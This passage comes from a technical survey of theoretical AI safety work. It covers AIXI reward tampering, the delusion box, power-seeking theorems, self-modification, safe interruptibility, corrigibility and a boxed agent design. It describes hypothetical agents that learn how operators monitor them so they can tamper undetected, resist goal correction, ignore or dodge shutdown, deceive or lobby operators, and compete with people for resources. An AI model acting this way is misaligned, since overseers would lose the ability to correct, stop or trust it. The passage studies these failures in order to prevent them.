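| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it | An agent in a sealed room, whose task ends if anyone opens the door |
| 6. An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win | An agent only about as capable as its operators |

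AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions by definition. The argument that other agents satisfy the first is that they could not perform well otherwise. For example, an agent that treats depressed patients better than a human therapist must be able to think of possible causes for a patient's depression. Whether trained neural networks also form hypotheses about their own reward and act on them is a disputed empirical question.

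The third assumption can fail even for AIXI. A dogmatic prior can give so much weight to the hypothesis that touching the camera leads to hell that AIXI leaves the camera alone, as long as its ordinary rewards are not too low. So no theorem can show that AIXI tampers with its reward under every universal prior. The usual defence of the assumption is that an agent that dismissed $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ without considering it would probably dismiss many other sensible hypotheses too, and become less competent. The dogmatic prior is an exception, because it hardly affects the agent's predictions. But it is artificial, and a designer who wanted to copy it would have to specify in advance everything that counts as touching the camera.

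### From tampering to competition for resources

If the test succeeds, nearly all the weight moves to $\mu_{\text{prox}}$, and the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Since no reward exceeds 1, it might seem that the agent would now have all it could get and would leave people alone. But it could still lose the signal. If it has a chance $\delta$ of losing it permanently at each step, its value is

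$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)} .$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this comes to 0.910 when $\delta$ is 1 in 1,000, 0.990 at 1 in 10,000, and 0.999 at 1 in 100,000. Each further tenfold reduction in $\delta$ adds less than the one before, but it always adds something, and the agent has no other use for its resources.

The Decoder's account of the argument lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the threats to the camera. Using more energy can always reduce these risks a little further, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* adds that people would have no energy left for things like growing food.

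All of this requires an agent that plans far ahead and can get hold of the resources. At one step per second, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives little weight to anything beyond the next eight minutes, which is too short a time to build defences around its reward. An agent whose only actions are messages on a screen could still get resources by persuading someone to run a program, and the program could go on protecting the camera after the operators had switched the agent off. No theorem shows that a plan of this kind would work. Under the fifth assumption, some such plan probably exists, and under the sixth, the agent would probably carry it out against human opposition.

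Human oversight can deter an agent from tampering with its reward, even if the agent knows exactly where that reward comes from. Suppose the agent is already sure of $\mu_{\text{prox}}$, and an attempt to seize the signal either succeeds and gives it reward 1 forever or ends with the agent switched off and no further reward. If the operators catch the attempt with probability $q$, its expected value is $1-q$, compared with 0.6 for good behaviour. The agent therefore behaves well at $q=0.5$, but it would tamper if $q$ fell below 0.4, so it can gain by lowering $q$, for example by learning how the operators monitor it.

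### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already asked which kinds of agent would tamper with their inputs if they could. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued even earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry. Ring and Orseau place a programmable filter, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can replace any observation with another. At first the box leaves every observation unchanged. They present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and give full proofs only where they can.

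The reinforcement learning agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, so the agent uses the box at the latest when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r} .$$

For $\bar r=0.6$ this is about 71 per cent. The card test needed only 1.5 per cent because the agent could try it for one step and go back, whereas this bound counts the agent's reward as zero if the box does not exist.

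An agent given a goal instead of a reward can also have reason to fake its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets utility only once, when its observations show that it has reached the goal. The utility starts at 1 and halves with every step of delay, so the agent uses the box to fake the shortest sequence of observations that would count. If reaching the goal takes 10 steps and faking it takes 3, a probability of 1 in 128 that the box exists is enough to justify faking it. Their prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each correct prediction, uses the box to make its observations easy to predict.

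Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more of the environments it considers possible. A faked observation reveals nothing about the world behind the box, so the agent has a reason to keep looking at the real one. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. An agent that is immune to self-deception may still be dangerous, because it can also learn by experimenting on people and their energy supplies.

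These agents risk nothing by deceiving themselves, because they can't die. Ring and Orseau therefore also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the environment can replace the reinforcement learning agent only with a "simpleton" that always shows itself a reward of 0. By using the box, the original agent gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as its code survives, and 0 whenever the simpleton is in its place. If it knows its environment, it behaves identically to an agent whose only purpose is to preserve its own code.

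Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still think clearly. It can fake the reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it can still see threats coming. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must falsify what they see of the world, which makes it harder for them to protect themselves. They might first look for a safe state by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and only then use the box.

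The result depends on utility being a function of observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends instead defining utility over the agent's model of the world, which requires the model to be accurate. Other designs for preventing tampering have their own theorems.

### Most reward functions favour keeping options open

The camera argument concerns an agent known to aim for a high signal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what can be said about an agent whose aim is unknown. They work with Markov decision processes that have a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in and each state has a reward.

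A small graph shows the idea. The agent can start by going left to a state called Off, where it stays forever, or right to a junction, where it chooses state A or state B and then stays in that state. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 to the three final states.

| Reward in Off | Reward in A | Reward in B | Best first move |
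|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Left |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Left |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Right |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Right |

Four of the six rearrangements favour going right, and two favour going left. The general proof swaps the rewards of Off and A, which turns any reward function that makes going left strictly best into one that makes going right strictly best. Different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many rearrangements favour right as favour left, whatever the initial rewards. Right gets its majority here from the rearrangements in which B has the highest reward. With 99 final states on the right instead of 2, and all rewards different, only one rearrangement in a hundred would favour going left.

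Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big] .$$

The average is over reward functions $R$, and $V^*_R$ is the best achievable discounted sum of rewards, not divided by $\Gamma_t$ here. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control the reward of the state it is already in. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, Off has power 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

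Still, the optimal action does not always lead to the state with more power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for most of the others it is a detour. Their clearest results concern choices in which the agent irreversibly gives up one set of final states for another. Being switched off often involves such a choice, and Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents would tend to avoid it.

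Turner and colleagues note that their theorem covers only optimal policies in small worlds that the agent fully observes, and that it does not prove a superintelligent agent would seek power. The theorem also counts all rearrangements of a reward function equally, which is a weakness because designers don't choose reward functions at random. They acknowledge this, but think it may be hard to specify one of the minority of reward functions that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

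The symmetry argument also differs from AIXI's formalism in that it allows the reward for being off to be as high as any other, whereas AIXI always treats death as a reward of exactly 0. As in the cliff example, whether the agent prefers to stay alive therefore depends on where zero lies in the reward range, not on how many options it keeps open.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that AIXI also maximises empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. But their derivation shows only that a learner's policy approaches AIXI's, not that AIXI's own policy maximises empowerment.

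### What survives under weaker assumptions

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models an agent that faces a finite decision tree and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome, rather than a discounted sum of rewards. The agent's utility function comes from a random process that favours no outcome over any other, rules out no utility function, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

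In this setting, a situation gives an agent more power if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider", and the argument that an agent would seek power depends on which one applies.

| Option X gives more power than option Y if | How likely a random agent is to choose X |
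|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | More likely than Y |
| X also lets the agent improve on any of Y's lotteries in every direction | Certain, apart from cases of probability zero |
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and more, once one relabels the outcomes | At least as likely as Y, and sometimes only equally likely |
| X lets the agent improve in every direction on a relabelled version of Y | More likely than Y |

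A dead agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, staying alive gives up no options, so survival meets the first definition. Free information also meets it, since the agent can always ignore what it learns.

The third row shows how easily the claim weakens. Suppose Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while X offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If outcomes 1 and 2 swap names, X contains Y's lottery and one more. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses Y, and an agent with the opposite preference chooses X. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option does not make X more likely to be chosen.

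Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents tend to choose. In an example with four possible outcomes, option X lets the agent eliminate one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. Option Y lets it raise one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth gets an expected utility of 1 from X and 5/6 from Y. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other three gets 1/3 from X and 1/2 from Y. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on what the agent wants, which the theorem was supposed to avoid relying on.

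Tarsney reports related criticisms from two philosophers. J. Dmitri Gallow complains that one can define power so that its usefulness becomes a tautology, and David Thorstad that the formal theorems don't support strong worries about catastrophe. Tarsney replies that the ranking problem matters less as the stakes rise. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected utility maximiser would prefer another situation. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If an agent has a good chance of getting it, we hardly need to know the agent's goals to predict that it will seek power, though we do need to know them in a world where many parties hold one another in check.

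An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever another suggests, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Showing that the agent's power would deprive people of theirs therefore requires a separate argument. The camera example provides one, because people can't use the energy that the agent uses.

### Reward as a signal of what people want

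A different objection is that AIXI solves the wrong problem. A critic of AIXI-based safety research raised it in a 2026 online discussion, without disputing the argument about AIXI itself. The critic says that developers in practice use reward as a signal to bring about the behaviour they want, whereas AIXI's formalism leaves out this purpose and makes the signal itself the thing to maximise. On this view, a perfect solution to the formal problem unsurprisingly ignores what the signal was for.

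The critic thinks useful AI is closer to an assistance game, in which the agent tries to further a person's goals but only the person knows what they are. Such an agent treats the reward as evidence about those goals. If it holds a card showing a 1 in front of the camera, it knows that the 1 came from the card, so it has neither learned what the person wants nor helped them get it.

One reply is that the ambiguity recurs when an agent learns a person's goals by observation, because it observes the person only through cameras and microphones. It may conclude that its task is to produce recordings of a satisfied person, which would also fit the data. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues list inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers goals from behaviour, among the approaches they have concerns about. The critic answers that people also know their senses can be fooled, yet still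 learn what others want. The critic also objects that the reply depends on a very crude signal from the human and on ranking the agent's hypotheses as AIXI would, although AIXI is not a solution to an assistance game.

The researchers whose plans prompted the objection also reply that they believe agents that keep learning and plan over long periods will converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though they concede that this claim needs to be made more rigorous. The critic expects commercial pressure to work against this. Developers now pretrain models on human-produced data and then reward them over short episodes through a fairly secure channel, because this produces roughly the behaviour they want. They would have little reason to lengthen the episodes if the reward signal stopped working.

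That expectation assumes that developers could tell which kind of agent they had. In the earlier example, the agent that knows where its reward comes from but has an even chance of getting caught behaves well and earns 0.6, just like an agent that takes the reward as evidence of what people want. Developers under commercial pressure would favour both equally until the odds of getting caught changed. Still, nobody has shown that training would produce an agent that behaves well only because it might get caught. The critic asks for a model of how this could happen, in which a series of agents, each better than the last at the assistance game, ends with one as indifferent to the purpose of the signal as AIXI.

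## Theorems on self-modification, reward tampering and interruption

An agent may be able to edit its own program. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug. If it types a certain command in place of a move, its utility function, the rule that scores its histories, becomes 1 in every situation. Their theorems show that whether an agent would type the command depends on how it values the future.

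### When an agent would rewrite its goal

In this model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function that will guide the agent from the next step on. The agent can choose to keep its current one. To value an action, the agent must assume which utility function will score the future and which policy will choose the later moves.

Suppose the agent scores 0.6 per step under its original utility function when it plays well and 0.1 when it plays arbitrary moves, with a discount factor of 0.9. It makes a good move now and either keeps its utility function or replaces it with the constant 1. After the replacement it has no reason to prefer one move to another, so assume it plays arbitrary moves from then on.

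| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later moves to come from | Value of keeping | Value of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have by then | Its present policy | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have by then | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The realistic agent's 0.15 is $0.1\cdot 0.6+0.9\cdot 0.1$, because only the first move is a good one.

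The hedonistic agent types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting its utility to 1 forever is optimal for it in every environment. Afterwards it may care only about surviving to enjoy the delusion, which could make it hard to stop. (It may also not care whether anyone stops it.)

The ignorant agent has no preference between keeping its program and rewriting it, so it may damage the program by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Designers who treat an agent as separate from its environment, as AIXI's formalism does, typically produce an ignorant agent.

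Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal. The theorem is that if its first policy is optimal, then every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the *original* utility function. In the proof, the agent rejects, at each step, any successor that would act badly after some possible next percept. That percept has a positive probability, so such a successor has a strictly lower expected utility than one that acts well there. The agent may still adopt a faster program that behaves the same way, and the designers don't need to penalise self-modification.

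The guarantee is on-policy, so a successor might behave badly after histories that the agent will never reach. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do. It covers only the utility function, so a realistic chess agent might still hack the program that reports the state of the board.

A realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one. Suppose the operators realise that they wanted the agent to teach beginners, and that adopting the new utility function would make it score only 0.1 per step by the old one. The agent values this correction at 0.15, the same as the delusion, so it resists the change. For the same reason, it may remove any part of its design that lowers its expected utility, and Everitt and colleagues give exploration schemes such as Thompson sampling as an example. An agent built to be asymptotically optimal might therefore lose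 that property by modifying itself.

### Reward functions that people can correct

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams to look for an agent that leaves its goal alone but lets people change it. These diagrams are graphs with a node for each action, state and reward, and an arrow wherever one directly influences another. Here the reward function is a program that the user can update and the agent may be able to alter, so it also gets a node at every step.

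In the diagram for an ordinary reinforcement learner, one path runs from the first action through the next state to the reward, which is how the designers want the agent to earn its reward. Another path runs from the action through the next step's reward function to the reward. The agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its actions to the reward it is maximising. So if a design has no such path through the reward function, the agent has no instrumental reason to tamper with it. If there is a path, tampering may or may not increase the reward.

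The test case is a small grid where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also set the rewards for rocks and for diamonds itself by stepping on two special squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner makes both rewards positive and collects everything.

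Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, now called current-reward-function optimisation. At step $k$, the agent scores all the later states in its plan with the reward function it has now. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at step $t$ and $S_t$ the state, the objective changes from

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\text{to}\quad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The agent cannot change $\Theta_k$, which is already in place when it acts, and changing a later reward function no longer raises the score directly. But a later reward function would still affect the agent's later actions, and an agent that takes this into account is again a realistic agent. In the grid, it leaves the special squares alone, but it also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

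The agent can instead plan as if its current reward function would determine all its later actions. This agent neither steps on the special squares nor avoids the user. It makes the same false assumption as the ignorant agent, but here the designers intend it. However, the agent doesn't prepare for a correction. While its reward function still favours rocks, for example, the agent might push a diamond into a corner and never be able to retrieve it. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

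Two other designs make the agent learn what people want. In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the intended reward function, which it doesn't know, and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the grid, the agent goes straight to the user. However, it never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to that reward. The designers have to specify this relation, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a value-learning agent with an imperfect representation of the reward function may ignore even a shutdown command, although a shutdown button is meant for cases where other assumptions have failed. A direct-learning agent could also go too far in seeking information, for instance by interrogating the user by force.

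In the *counterfactual* design, the agent maximises the reward function that would have been in force if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent's actual actions cannot change that function. But the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, which could include any correction made in response to something the agent did.

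The most important condition for these results is that the reward function is private, so that nothing else in the world reacts to it directly. If other parties could read it, the agent might rewrite its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate.

None of these designs deals with the card in front of the camera, because the card changes the input to the reward function, not the function itself. One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a suitable reward function exists, namely one that rewards only following that policy. But anyone who could write that function could write the policy directly.

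A more practical idea is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. An agent that remembers holding up the card still believes the display shows 0.6, so its reward is 0.6. This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. The observations must also sometimes reveal how the task is really going, or an agent trained to predict them has no reason to represent it. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining belief-based rewards with the version of current-reward-function optimisation that accepts corrections.

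### Learning from interrupted experience

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) also relies on planning as if nothing will change. In its example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or, for more reward, carry boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, only to keep it dry. The robot learns that going outside brings less reward than it would without the interruptions, so it starts to prefer sorting.

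Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, so that it is not part of the environment at all. Let $I(h_{<t})$ be the probability that the agent's own program calls for an interruption after history $h_{<t}$, for example because it has received a signal from the operator's button. The call takes effect with probability $\theta_t$, which is also part of the agent's design, and the agent must then follow the policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$. Neither number describes how likely the operator is to press the button. The interrupted agent acts according to

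$$\pi^{\theta}(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\theta_tI(h_{<t})\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a_t\mid h_{<t})+\big(1-\theta_tI(h_{<t})\big)\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t}).$$

The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is some sequence $\theta_t$ tending to 1 for which

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0$$

along the histories that $\pi^\theta$ generates. As with asymptotic optimality, there is also a weak version, for the average gap. Both values here assume that no further interruptions occur. So the agent lives through any number of interruptions and still learns to act as if each one were the last.

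Maximising reward under interruptions can conflict with this. Suppose that in state 1, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ gives 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, $a$ gives 1 again, but the operator may force the agent to take $b$, which gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, always choosing $a$ has a value of 1 without interruptions. If the operator interrupts at least half the time in state 2, that value falls to at most 0.875. Staying in state 1 has a value of 0.9, so an agent that accounts for the interruptions avoids state 2.

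Whether a learning rule picks up this bias depends on a small detail. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action $a$ in each state $s$. After an action that pays $r$ and leads to state $s'$, they move the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\ \text{ (Q-learning)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{t+1})\ \text{ (Sarsa)},$$

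where $a_{t+1}$ is the action the agent actually takes next. When the operator forces $b$ in state 2, Q-learning still uses the value of $a$, the better action there. Sarsa uses the value of $b$, so it learns to stay in state 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also repair Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from its own policy in place of the forced one. The proofs assume a finite world without traps, and it is unclear whether every algorithm has such a repair.

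The agent must also keep exploring, which it can't do if interruptions always succeed. If an operator stopped the robot at the door every time, it would never learn what is outside. So in one version of the Q-learning result, the probability that a requested interruption fails shrinks only like $1/\log t$.

### Interrupting an idealised agent

AIXI is not safely interruptible in general environments. Safe interruptibility includes the case where nobody ever interrupts, so it implies asymptotic optimality, which AIXI lacks even in the weak sense. Orseau and Armstrong instead study an incomputable agent that Lattimore and Hutter proved weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. The agent goes through a list of these environments and acts optimally for the first one consistent with its history. At random times $t$, it explores by taking about $\log t$ random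 actions in a row.

With a few changes, this agent is weakly safely interruptible in the same class of environments. The agent's working hypothesis only ever moves down the list and never passes the true environment, so it eventually stops changing. Suppose it settles on a false hypothesis that keeps costing it reward. Some run of actions, no longer than a fixed number $\tau$, would then refute the hypothesis. The chance that the agent starts exploring at step $t$, gets through $\tau$ steps without interruption and happens to pick the right actions is at least about

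$$\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\Big(\frac{1}{\log t}\Big)^{\tau}\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|^{\tau}},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions. These chances are tiny, but they add up to infinity over the steps where the hypothesis is costing reward. The refutation therefore happens with probability one, contradicting the assumption that the agent had settled.

The theorem sets $\theta_t=1-1/\log(t+1)$. With natural logarithms, about 7 per cent of attempts to interrupt the agent at step one million have no effect. The figure would be about 38 per cent if the agent explored as rarely as in Lattimore and Hutter's original design. Attempts at different steps succeed or fail independently, so trying again at the next step usually works, and the probability of three failures in a row is about 1 in 2,600.

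But the proof requires these occasional failures, which limit what the button can prevent. The same sum diverges for any fixed run of actions, so an agent that keeps spending a fixed share of its time near a cliff will eventually walk over the edge, even if the operator presses the button every time. The theorem thus shows that a very capable learner needn't come to resist interruption, but not that interruption will keep the learner, or anyone near it, safe.

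### Indifference and its failures

An agent that expects no further interruptions has no reason to disable the button, but also no reason to maintain it or prepare for its use. Orseau and Armstrong point out that if someone stopped the agent every night at 2 a.m., we would want it to put its work in order first, which may require a completely different solution.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had tried to specify how an agent should treat its shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too, and otherwise it should pursue its normal goal. A natural attempt gives the agent a fixed utility $c$ for shutting down when told to, and its normal utility if nobody presses the button.

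Suppose the agent expects a normal utility of 0.8 and the chance of a press is 1/2. The agent can deceive the operators, which reduces this chance to 1/10, or provoke them, which raises it to 9/10. Either action lowers normal utility by 0.1.

| Action | Expected utility | Better than doing neither if |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither | $0.4+0.5c$ | |
| Deceive the operators | $0.63+0.1c$ | $c<0.575$ |
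| Provoke the operators | $0.07+0.9c$ | $c>0.825$ |

A value of $c$ between these limits prevents both, but the range narrows as the agent loses less by manipulating. If it loses nothing, only $c=0.8$ works, which makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues argue that penalising manipulation instead would not be enough, because the agent would look for forms of manipulation that the penalty doesn't cover.

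Indifference methods set this compensation automatically. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) applies one to an agent whose reward function people can replace. At each replacement, the agent receives the optimal value under the old function minus the optimal value under the new one. If these values are 0.8 and 0.3, it receives 0.5, so it neither gains nor loses from the replacement.

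In Holtman's simulation, the agent runs a car factory and at first gets more reward for petrol cars than for electric ones. After six steps, people update the reward function to favour electric cars, unless the agent has lobbied them to wait. If each round of lobbying delays the update by five steps, an agent without compensation lobbies about once every five steps, and the update never happens during the 25-step run. An agent with compensation never lobbies, however effective lobbying would be. Holtman proves that an agent with compensation always acts as if its current reward function will never change.

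The proof also implies that the agent is indifferent to who controls its future reward functions, so it has no reason to keep a thief away from the terminal. Holtman lists other failures known from the literature, including dismantling the button for spare parts and building helpers that have no button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an indifferent agent that meets an extended list of requirements, including one on helpers, but meeting them depends on physical design measures and a favourable environment.

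Another variant evaluates each plan twice, once as if the shutdown request had come and once as if it hadn't. The agent therefore prepares for both cases and doesn't build helpers that would disobey the request. But in an example from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), manipulating a person earns the agent a little extra reward and may also stop the person from asking for shutdown. The agent is indifferent to whether the person asks, so it manipulates them for the extra reward. It would obey a request, but the person may never make one, and on average ends up worse off than if the agent had shut down.

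Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that avoids this. It requires the agent to obey shutdown instructions and to keep the person able to judge when shutdown is needed. But the requirement is defined using the person's true utility function, and anyone who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it directly.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment where the agent can shut itself down and rewire its rewards. This agent counts the rewired rewards in full towards what it maximises. An agent that scores the future with its current reward function would not, so the result doesn't settle whether such an agent could meet the requirements.

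It is also unclear whether all five are desirable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

### AIXI with other utility functions

The agents above have utility functions or adjustable rewards, while AIXI's definition has only a reward signal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means, roughly, that events in the distant future make little difference to utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an undiscounted agent can collect a single reward of $1-1/t$ by acting at step $t$, waiting one more step is always better.

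Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop predicting at some point, and a utility function over complete histories doesn't score a history that breaks off. The extension therefore needs a rule for valuing such histories, which AIXI's definition leaves implicit. Martin and colleagues interpret the break as death, so the designer must assign a utility to the unfinished history. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of distributing that probability over possible futures and values its policy by its expected utility under the worst one. This worst-case average is called the Choquet integral.

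For ordinary AIXI the two readings agree. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst possible future gives reward 0 forever, which has the same value as death. The readings differ when the lowest reward is not 0. Suppose the only rewards are 1 and 2, and step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Action 1 gives reward 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives reward 2, but with probability 1/2 the hypothesis breaks off before the agent receives anything. The table also includes the common practice of rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

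| Treatment of the missing future | Value of always choosing 1 | Value of always choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, valued at the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

The agent that assumes the worst chooses action 2, which the agent afraid of death avoids. It assumes that the worst future gives a reward of 1 per step, the same as the safe action, so it expects no loss from action 2.

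Worst-case valuation also stops a contented agent from jumping off a cliff when 1 is subtracted from every reward. The subtraction lowers the worst case too, so the agent's choice stays the same. But the agent's caution now depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. In the example, adding 0 to the list reduces the worst-case value of action 2 from 4/3 to 2/3, even if no action ever yields a reward of 0, and the agent switches to the safe action.

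## A boxed agent that plans one episode at a time

Power over the outside world helps a reward maximiser only if that power can still change rewards the agent cares about. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) design an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) so that outside power can never change those rewards. Under stated assumptions, they prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor and, with high probability, stops predicting that outside power would help it gain reward.

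### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts at most $m$ steps. Pressing the button to open the room's only door ends the episode. The door unlocks only after every remaining step has received a reward of 0 and a blank observation. The next episode starts when an operator comes back and the door locks again.

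The safety argument assumes that no information leaves the room in any other way. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outside. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, explosives destroy the whole setup. They rate the risk this poses to the operator well below a coal miner's. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

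At the start of episode $i$, BoMAI picks the environment $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ that currently has the highest weight, and follows the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$V^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}(h_{<i})=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}r_{(i,j)}\,\Big|\,h_{<i}\Big],$$

where $h_{<i}$ is the history before the episode and $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at its step $j$. Later episodes count for nothing. AIXI averages over all its hypotheses, whereas BoMAI plans with the leading one alone.

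Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent earns 0.6 per step. After 40 steps, it could persuade the operator to go out and run a program that seizes the world's computers. Opening the door would make the agent lose the remaining 60 steps of reward, 36 in total, and whatever the program achieved would come too late to affect any of the 100 rewards. If the agent waited until the last step, it would lose no reward but still gain none. So the agent is indifferent to outside power, which is weaker than being averse to it.

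### When the mentor takes over

BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor, who is not the operator and who chooses all the actions in some episodes. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a forum post about an early version, Cohen explains that an agent curious enough to explore for itself would have to try even killing everyone, which is also the problem with asymptotically optimal agents.

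The mentor takes over episode $i$ with probability

$$p_i=\min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i\},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant and $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the information that the agent expects to gain from watching the mentor. More precisely, it is the expected KL divergence from the agent's weights after such an episode to its weights before it. The weights cover both the possible environments and the possible policies of the mentor.

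The agent needs the mentor less and less. Since $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is at least $p_i/\eta$ and the mentor takes over with probability $p_i$, the agent expects to gain at least $p_i^2/\eta$ from episode $i$. Its total expected gain can't exceed the entropy of its prior, which measures how uncertain it was at the start. If this entropy is finite and the prior gives positive weight to both the true environment and the mentor's true policy, then

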